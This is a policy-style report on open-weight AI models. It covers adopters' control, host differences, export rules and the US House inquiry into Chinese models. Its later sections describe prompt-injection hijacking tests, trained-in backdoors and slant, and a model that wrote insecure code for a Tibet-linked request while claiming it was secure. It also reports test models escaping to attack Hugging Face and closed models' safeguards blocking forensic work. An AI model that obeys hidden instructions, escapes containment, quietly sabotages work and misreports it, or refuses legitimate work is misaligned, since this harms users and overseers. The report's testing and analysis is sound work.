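# Open-weight AI models: how much control adopters gain, and what they must still test and answer for

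## What an open-weight release hands over

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. For many of the best-known AI systems, the company that trained the model instead keeps it on its own computers and sells access, so customers send requests and receive answers without having a copy of the model. The developer is the organisation that trains an open-weight model and publishes its weights, and an adopter is an organisation that uses the downloaded model, changed or unchanged.

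Developers advertise open weights as a way for adopters to control the AI they depend on. Amazon (2026), which released its model Ergo on 1 December, says customers think open weights "put them in control of their AI". The French company Mistral promises developers, businesses and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the real benefits of open weights include private hosting and tailoring to particular tasks. It also warns that users can remove a released model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. How far these claims conflict depends on what the download contains and who can do what with it afterwards.

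### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which is the fixed recipe for combining those numbers with input text. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the model's output closer to what the developer wants. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

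The weights can take up enough memory to be a practical problem. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. Loading it takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, or 405 at 8 bits, while the graphics processor the paper used as its standard held 80. Using fewer bits per weight, which is a form of compression, makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes lowers its quality.

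Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It takes far less data and computing than the original training, but more than inference. Solaiman and colleagues put full fine-tuning of the same Llama model at 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what running it at 16 bits requires. Less demanding methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. A derivative is a model made by changing, merging or compressing a released one.

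Further training can change a model substantially without changing its size. Mistral previewed its Large 4 model in early October 2026, then gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model makes attempts at tasks and is adjusted to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%.

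A built-in safeguard is safe behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, that the developer has trained into the same weights as the model's other abilities. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, averaged over prompts from three public test sets. An external safeguard is a protection outside the weights, such as a filter, a log or a limit on who may use the model. Some filters are separate AI models, called guard models, that screen requests or answers for harmful content. A download always includes the built-in safeguards, but it includes external ones only if the developer publishes them too.

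### What a release contains, and what it leaves out

People often call open-weight models "open source", a term from software, where openness depends mostly on access to the human-readable source code. An AI system has more parts. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide it into data, model artifacts (chiefly the weights), source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure, and argue that a developer can open or close each separately. Neither "open" nor "closed" usefully describes a model with open weights and secret training data.

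There are two common ways to measure how open a model release is. One is *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) from LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation. It lists 17 components of a model and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class before it.

| Class | What the developer must publish | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
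| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, data card | Use, change and pass on the model; fine-tune it; build a product |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Also the code for training, inference and testing, the test data, and supporting tools | Understand the training process; check the developer's test claims |
| I, Open Science Model | Also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper, and weights saved partway through training | Audit the model end to end; build a similar one |

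A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and risks. A data card summarizes the training data but does not include it.

The other yardstick is the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the long-standing definition of open-source software. The AI definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of all the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release the data itself, some of which it may have no right to share. The definition requires more than the Linux Foundation's Class III and, on data, less than its Class I.

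Most well-known releases fall short of the Open Source Initiative's standard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that most leading models described as open source should be called open-weight, because their developers publish neither the datasets nor the training pipeline. Osborne (2025), writing for the Linux Foundation in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, makes the same complaint and also criticises "open-washing", the use of the word "open" for releases whose licences do not meet the accepted definition.

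Large 4 is a fair example. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article in the German trade press, Mistral published the weights, a compressed version, a model card and a licence, with a detailed technical report to follow. The licence allows almost everything, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. Because of that condition alone, the licence fails the "any purpose" test in both yardsticks. The condition doesn't affect a hospital or an engineering firm that runs the model internally, since internal use is free. The missing training data affect every adopter. Mistral describes Large 4 as having a "clear lineage from inception to release", but adopters can't check that directly from the weights.

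### From developer to end user

Between the developer and the person typing a question there may be several other parties, each with its own levers.

The developer has the most ways to control a model, and nearly all of them work only before release. It picks the training data, trains in the safeguards and writes the licence, often with an acceptable use policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses. It can run a worst-case test, which measures what the model could do if a capable outsider removed its safeguards. It can also estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI says it cut hacking data before it released the weights of its newest model. Nobody further down the chain can do this, because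 an adopter can train the model further but cannot change the data it was originally trained on.

A modifier is anyone who changes the weights, whether or not they also use the changed model. Modifiers fine-tune, merge and compress models and can publish the results, so an adopter may be downloading the work of a stranger two or three steps removed from the original developer. A modifier can strengthen a safeguard, remove it, or damage it by accident.

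A host runs an open-weight model on its own computers for customers. Within a day of the release of Large 4's weights, customers could use the model through OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft as well as Mistral. A host decides which version to run and can filter requests, keep logs and cut off a customer. An adopter that switches to a host therefore leaves the developer's service but doesn't take over all the work that service did.

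The adopter chooses the model, its job, and the data and tools to connect to it, adds external safeguards, and decides who may use the system and when a human must check the result. End users have very little control. They can choose how to word their requests, complain, or stop using the product.

One organisation often has several of these roles. Amazon developed Ergo and also hosts it on Bedrock, its service for running models in the cloud. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, notes that customers can instead download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, run Ergo on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. A bank that did all this would be both adopter and modifier, with no outside host.

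### A developer's service and a downloaded copy

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can filter what goes in and out, log who asks for what, patch the model when it finds a fault, and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working as before.

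Tse and colleagues point out that a patch to an open-weight model likewise helps only if adopters choose to install it. KIberblick reports that Mistral noticed after the preview of Large 4 that the model might make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that the company plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Anyone running the weights independently will have to download the new version to benefit.

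The safeguards released with the model are also weaker than they were on the developer's computers. A user who has the model can switch off an external filter, as Casper and colleagues observe, and with enough fine-tuning can undo any model's built-in safeguards. Closed models differ only in degree, since clever prompts can get harmful answers out of them too, and Tse and colleagues concede that even closed providers see little of what their customers do with the answers.

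Some adopters choose an open-weight model solely because the developer is not involved in running it. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy, freedom to fine-tune and guaranteed access to the same version among the benefits of running a model locally. A developer that can patch a model can also change or retire a version that a customer was happy with.

### Six powers

In their announcements, Amazon and Mistral use "control" to refer to at least six separate powers. A release gives adopters some of these powers completely and others hardly at all.

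1. To run and keep the model. Anyone with suitable hardware gets this from the download itself, and no supplier can take the copy back.
2. To know what is in it. The weights are visible but not readable. Tse and colleagues note that some research into how models work requires direct access to them, so possession helps, but a list of a trillion numbers does not tell an adopter which texts the developer used or which habits it trained in.
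3. To change it. Fine-tuning is open to every holder of the weights, including people who want the safeguards gone.
4. To test it. An adopter can examine the exact version it will use, as often as it likes and from the inside. It still needs suitable tests and people who can interpret them. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully.
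5. To supervise its use. Filters, logs and access limits become the job of whoever runs the model. The developer's monitoring staff do not come with the file.
6. To answer for it. Somebody has to explain a failure, put it right and perhaps pay for it. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification and redistribution, often across borders, make it harder to establish who that is.

### Where open models stand in late 2026

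Three large releases came within five weeks that autumn. Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has about one trillion parameters, on 29 October. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

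How far open-weight models trail the best closed models depends heavily on the test. Amazon's own comparison included two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores below are the percentages of tasks each model completed on a single try.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public coding test) | Amazon's private coding test | Amazon's private test of very long tasks |
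|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |

On the public test, two open models beat both closed models. On private tasks that Amazon kept out of training, the best open model trails the closed models by 15 to 20 points, and the gap is wider on very long tasks. Amazon has a product to sell and drew the private tasks from its own businesses, which may favor Ergo over Kimi, but it is hard to see how that would favor Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The private results are probably the better guide for an adopter whose work does not resemble a public benchmark.

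Broader rankings also differ. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model had come so close before. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the firm's index. Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index that autumn, so the two gaps may not be comparable. Large 4 scores well below Kimi K3.1 Pro, with KIberblick giving it 26 points on the new version, where the leader had 59.

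Open models lag closed ones by several months. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that they trailed by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its later results suggest that the gap has broadly held. In its newest tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Amazon's figures for ordinary software work are consistent with that lag, since Ergo beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from the spring, by ten points on the private coding test.

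## Running the model oneself, and the dependence that remains

The ability to run and keep the model is the most nearly complete form of control that an open-weight release gives adopters. Hrant Kostanyan makes the case for it in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), which likens using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. A company that runs an open model can keep its data on its own computers, choose when to change versions, and carry on if the developer raises prices. Companies that run open-weight models get much of this, but they still depend on chip makers, cloud companies, future releases and governments.

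### What an adopter gains

Privacy is the simplest gain. A hospital that uses a closed model sends its patients' notes to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and has to trust a contract about how they are handled. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the notes stay there, and the servers don't need an internet connection. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency's account of a congressional inquiry, mentions a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet.

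An adopter can also keep using the same version of a model, because the weights are a file that stays the same until somebody replaces it. A bank that has spent three months checking a model against its own rules can use that version for years. If the model were closed, its developer might retire that version.

A supplier also cannot cut off an adopter that runs the model itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). A foreign company already running downloaded weights on its own servers would have been unaffected. The restrictions did not last, but IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that the episode unnerved executives, who warned that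 it could undercut Washington's effort to promote American AI abroad. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan predicts that much of the world will lean, at least on the margin, toward Chinese open-weight models.

An adopter with its own copy of a model can also use it for unusual tasks without the developer's permission. Kostanyan gives the example of the July 2026 attack, in which experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack logs, but the models' safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking and blocked it. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Attackers can also use open-weight models without the developer's permission.

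The last part of the case concerns market power. Kostanyan cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' working use of language models through APIs, the interfaces by which one company's software calls another's model. Providers with that much of the market can set prices and terms. With an open-weight model, several hosts can sell access to the same weights, and a customer who dislikes one host's price can move to another without changing models. The 88% figure may leave out companies that run weights on their own servers, since it counts only API use.

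Many of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open models and signed an industry letter that gathered more than two hundred signatories within a week in July. Microsoft (2026), which hosts the letter on its website and earns money from hosting open-weight models, endorses the claim that these models give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". Support also comes from civil society. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, calls openness a path to long-term independence.

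### Three companies that use Chinese models

Some of the best evidence on what adopters control comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which would prefer that those companies use different models, published it on 20 November 2026. Over seven months the committees collected documents, written answers and briefings from the home-rental company Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

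Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a second, fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so Alibaba has no account to suspend or price to raise. IANS reports that the committees accept that user data are much less likely to go directly to China when a company hosts the models in the United States.

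Airbnb's models run on an American service provider's infrastructure, so the company still has a supplier that can change its prices or suffer an outage. If that happens, Airbnb can move the weights elsewhere, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do. Airbnb also had no say in how Alibaba originally trained Qwen.

DoorDash provides the only figures on switching models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in uses that cost at least $5,000 each in computing and serving. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

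DoorDash uses a router, software that chooses which model gets each task, and sends lower-level work to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, according to a Chinese news report on the inquiry into the company's use of Kimi (Yang, 2026, *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查*). DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote that in internal tests Kimi K2.6 combined with Anthropic's Fable 5 beat a pair of Anthropic models at lower cost. If a router already chooses between models task by task, engineers can replace one by changing a setting and rerunning their tests. A model embedded in a larger system is harder to remove, because engineers write prompts, fine-tuning data and error handling to suit the way it behaves.

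Anysphere went further than the other two and built a product on another company's open weights. It trained Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on top of a base model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Anysphere controlled the additional training and what it sold, but Cursor's customers received a closed product. They could not download Composer 2 or choose its base, and the public learned what the base was only after an independent developer identified it.

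### How far to trust the House report

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the two Republican chairmen behind the report, say they want a national effort to build American open-weight models. They also want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. The press release for the inquiry, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China in its headline of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The committees call the three companies in the report illustrative, not exhaustive, so they can't be taken as a representative sample of American business.

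The chairmen mainly compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers bought it anyway because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

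DoorDash's answers don't fit that comparison well. It estimated six months at most for its hardest case and expected to replace most of the rest almost at once. DoorDash had a reason to play down its dependence to Congress, but the committees printed its answer even though it weakened their case. The foreword makes a better point about software: people can adapt a model, rename it and pass it into other products, so finding every copy may be harder than finding a radio on a mast. Anysphere is a good example. Removing a model from a known place looks like modest work in the DoorDash case, but finding where Chinese weights are running across an economy could take much more.

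The fullest reply came in August, after the committees had written to DoorDash but before they published their findings. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes several Chinese commentators who call the inquiry political. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies argues that companies can download and host open-weight models themselves, and that politicians are using national security as a pretext to protect leading American AI firms. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance, calls the inquiry interference in normal commercial decisions and warns of higher costs. DoorDash said only that it supported American AI leadership and looked forward to discussing its safe use of AI with the committees.

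Li is right that hosting a model at home removes the developer from day-to-day operation, and the committees make a similar point about user data. But hosting it at home does not rule out unwelcome behaviour trained into the model, which the House report also alleges.

### Chips, staff and hosts

Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, but somebody had to pay for the computers, which are expensive for the largest models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, enough to fill 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would halve the memory they need. Processing requests takes additional memory, and an adopter that wants to keep running after a hardware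 failure needs a second set of processors. Newer processors hold more but cost more.

A company that sends a model a few hundred questions a day will leave such machines idle most of the time, and may well pay less by renting from a host that spreads the cost over many customers. Airbnb's volume, about 330,000 conversations and summaries a day, makes dedicated machines much easier to justify. Smaller models cost less to run, and many jobs, such as sorting support tickets, don't need trillions of weights.

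IAPP's column applies the same reasoning to countries. It argues that China cannot afford enough computing power to run AI centrally for the world, and that giving the weights away leaves the countries that adopt its models to pay for running them. Those countries then need chips, and the United States and its allies control exports of the best ones. A government that runs a Chinese model on American processors may no longer depend on any one company's AI service, but it now has to worry about what both the Chinese and U.S. governments might do.

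An organisation that runs its own model also needs skilled staff to install it, keep it running at night, patch the software around it and notice when its answers get worse. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, gives open weights eight out of ten for operational control, provided the owner has the skill to run them. An organisation without that skill will hire a managed service and "quietly re-open the door" to dependence on an outside supplier.

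An adopter that relies on a host to run the model is also less sure of exactly what is running. Two hosts can advertise the same model and give customers noticeably different results.

- Precision. One host may run the weights at 16 bits and another at 8 or 4 to save memory. Any loss of quality need not fall evenly: a model may still chat fluently while making more errors in long calculations.
- Formatting. Before a request reaches the model, the host's software wraps it in markers that show where the user's words begin and end and which tools the model may call. Developers train models on one particular format. If a host gets a detail wrong, the model can misread instructions or produce tool calls that other software rejects.
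- Limits. A host may cap the length of a document, or how long the model can reason before it answers. The weights are identical, but the model gets less room to work.
- Additions. Some hosts put filters in front of the model or add their own instructions to every request.

An adopter can check for all of this by running the same set of its own tasks on each host and comparing the scores, ideally alongside a copy run at full precision. It needs enough tasks to tell a real difference from chance. If two hosts each complete about 80% of separate random samples of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4 percentage points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance, while a 10-point gap is probably real. Using the same tasks on both hosts usually reduces the uncertainty. The check also needs repeating, because a host can change its software or compression without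 changing the model's name.

Competition between hosts therefore lets adopters leave one host for another, though each move requires some testing. Only an adopter that runs the weights on machines it controls can be sure that nothing has changed since the last test.

### The next version

A model that is never updated gradually becomes outdated, because its training data doesn't cover later events and newer models outperform it. Adopters can keep using it, but most will eventually want a replacement, and only someone able to train a new model can provide one.

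National AI projects show how few suppliers of open-weight models there are. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Seventeen train from scratch, 19 start from existing open weights, and four do both. The 23 projects that start from an existing model name 36 base models between them, because some use more than one. The table shows the five main families.

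| Model family | Developer | Times used, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (US) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI (US) | 3 |

Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all have models built on Llama. Meta has since said that its newer model, Muse Spark, is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Chavez reports that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. The Greek model will keep working whatever Meta does, but its developers will have to find a different base for their next model if Meta publishes no successor to Llama. They can reuse the Greek texts and test questions they have collected, but not the training, because adjustments made to one model's weights do not carry over to a model with different weights.

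Some governments have decided to train their own models. Chavez notes that European output in 2025 came increasingly from projects that started from scratch, among them Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA. Training from scratch is the most complete answer to dependence on outside developers, and the most expensive. Most of these projects also publish their weights, which gives other adopters more models to choose from.

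American companies face a similar shortage. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading public repository over the preceding year, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the House report, so the ranking has probably changed. A strong release from a company with its own chips and cloud business gives adopters a better choice, but it doesn't guarantee that another will follow.

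New versions can also come with new terms. The House report's foreword says that recent Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which the committees see as the start of a phase in which developers seek a return on their earlier generosity. Mistral's licence for Large 4 also requires companies that sell hosted access to negotiate separate agreements. IANS points out that an adopter can keep using a downloaded model even if the developer changes the terms for newer ones. A small company can mostly ignore such clauses, but one that expects to grow should find out what the threshold is before it builds a product on the model.

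### Governments that may close the door

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they propose to ban or restrict, 23 of which concern AI. PBS News reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

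According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposals cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempt access through APIs. If the ministries adopt that wording, a foreign company might still be able to rent the strongest Chinese models from China but no longer download new ones, which would reverse the usual argument for open weights. Foreign users would then send their data to China, which Airbnb avoids by running Qwen in the United States.

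Observers disagree about how likely this is. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Even before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) expected that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), takes the middle view that Beijing is not cutting off access now but is making clear that it can.

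Beijing has sent mixed signals for some time. According to CNAS, Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the same speech also called for security and controllability, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. So far the releases have continued. After the draft came out, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the 2-trillion line. Adopters can expect more Chinese models in the coming months, but shouldn't commit to a five-year plan that depends on them.

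Export rules affect future downloads much more than past ones, because a government that restricts exports can't reach the copies already on foreign servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on open-weight models can work only at particular chokepoints.

The adopter's own government can still force it to stop using a model it runs itself. As of October the United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a policy of procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors. The House chairmen would go further and bar the models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. A software company with federal customers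 could then have to remove Qwen even if it owned its copy outright and ran it on its own machines. For an American adopter that sells to the government, this is probably a more pressing risk than any decision by the Chinese ministries. DoorDash's six months is a useful planning figure, since a company with one deeply embedded model would not be ready for a rule that took effect in three.

### Giving weights away to win the market

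One explanation for why developers spend enormous sums on models and then release them for free is that they gain influence over the markets that form around them. A company gives away one layer of a technology, adopters build on it, and the company or its allies sell them what they need next, such as hosting, chips, support or the next version. On this view, openness in one layer makes adopters dependent in the others, so they have less control than they think.

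Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, supports the argument with the example of Chinese telecoms in Ethiopia. Subsidised equipment got a Chinese supplier into the country's network, and it took Ethiopia years, and a rival supplier that was also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment because they cost the adopter almost nothing and are useless without the technology around them. The House report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe China's approach as a mix of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes benefits to China's own industry. Developers around the world improve the models that Chinese companies release, and open weights could help Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's,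 whose position rests partly on software that most AI developers already use.

The American cases support only part of this. Airbnb took the free layer from Alibaba and the rest from American suppliers. DoorDash used at least two dozen model families, including Chinese models and Anthropic's, and could stop using most of them almost at once. Neither company had bought anything from a Chinese developer, so if Alibaba and Moonshot AI released their weights to sell these companies something later, they had not yet succeeded. Both companies also had capable engineers and a large domestic cloud industry to turn to, which Ethiopia did not have when it built its phone network.

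The argument is stronger for a country that gets the model, the data centre and the engineers from the same place. Weinstein, an expert quoted by Axios, warns of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. Such a country could still copy the weights freely, but it might have nowhere else to run them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models in Europe replaces one dependency with another. A European company that adopts one more carefully, by running it on a European host and regularly testing a second model, is much less exposed than one that buys everything from a single supplier.

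The same commercial logic applies to Western developers. Amazon gives away Ergo and sells the cloud service on which many customers will run it. Customers can still take Ergo to another cloud, but their prompts, logs, access rules and staff training may be harder to move than the weights.

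## Behaviour trained in before the adopter arrives

Airbnb can keep guests' messages off Chinese servers by running Qwen in the United States, but it is still running a model that Alibaba trained. A downloaded model may slant its answers on political subjects or write less secure code for some customers. It may also contain a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Researchers have measured slant and less secure code in models that companies already use, but nearly all the public evidence on backdoors comes from models that researchers poisoned on purpose.

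### Why nobody can read the weights

An ordinary program is a list of instructions. If a programmer had written one to treat customers in Tibet differently, an auditor could search the source code for "Tibet" and find the line. A language model has no such line. It converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. Many of the same weights help to translate French, add up an invoice and answer a question about Tibet. Training a new behaviour into the model can shift millions of weights slightly, and no single weight means anything by itself.

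An auditor could at least see what the model learned from by examining its training data, but most developers don't publish that data, and model cards often contain little information about it. Adopters therefore learn about a model mainly by giving it tasks and watching what it does.

### Government tests of slant and hijacking

Some of the best public tests of inherited behaviour come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so none of Z.ai's external filters could affect the results. It set GLM-5.2 to work in a simulated office as an agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks. CAISI then tested whether the model could be hijacked, meaning that it would obey malicious instructions hidden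 in its emails, calendar entries and documents.

CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It also used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted this program longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. CAISI tested those closed models with their developers' external safeguards switched on, so it was comparing weights alone with complete services.

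GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits and stated no malicious purpose. CAISI did not test the model for political slant. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking.

In December 2025, CAISI published results measuring slant in Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model. The testers asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and calculated the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers matched. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the slant, which could matter if it also served customers in Chinese.

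In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI expanded its set of questions before testing Kimi, so Kimi's scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek did worse in the hijacking tests, where its most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

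In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking figure supports that claim better than the slant in English does, since the slant was only two or three percentage points above the level in American models. But GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well less than a year later, so the weakness seems specific to certain models rather than general to Chinese ones.

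*AI Integrity*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, ranks political bias as the least worrying kind of hidden behaviour because standard tests detect it fairly easily. But testers have to think of the right subject. Just Security reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states, a subject few companies buying a customer-service model would have asked about.

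### Weaker code for some customers

Slant is harder to notice when it affects the quality of the model's work. The security company CrowdStrike looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 in late 2025. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, includes a request for code to process PayPal payments. The model wrote a secure version. When the researchers added that the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the program, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid code. Its response still described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

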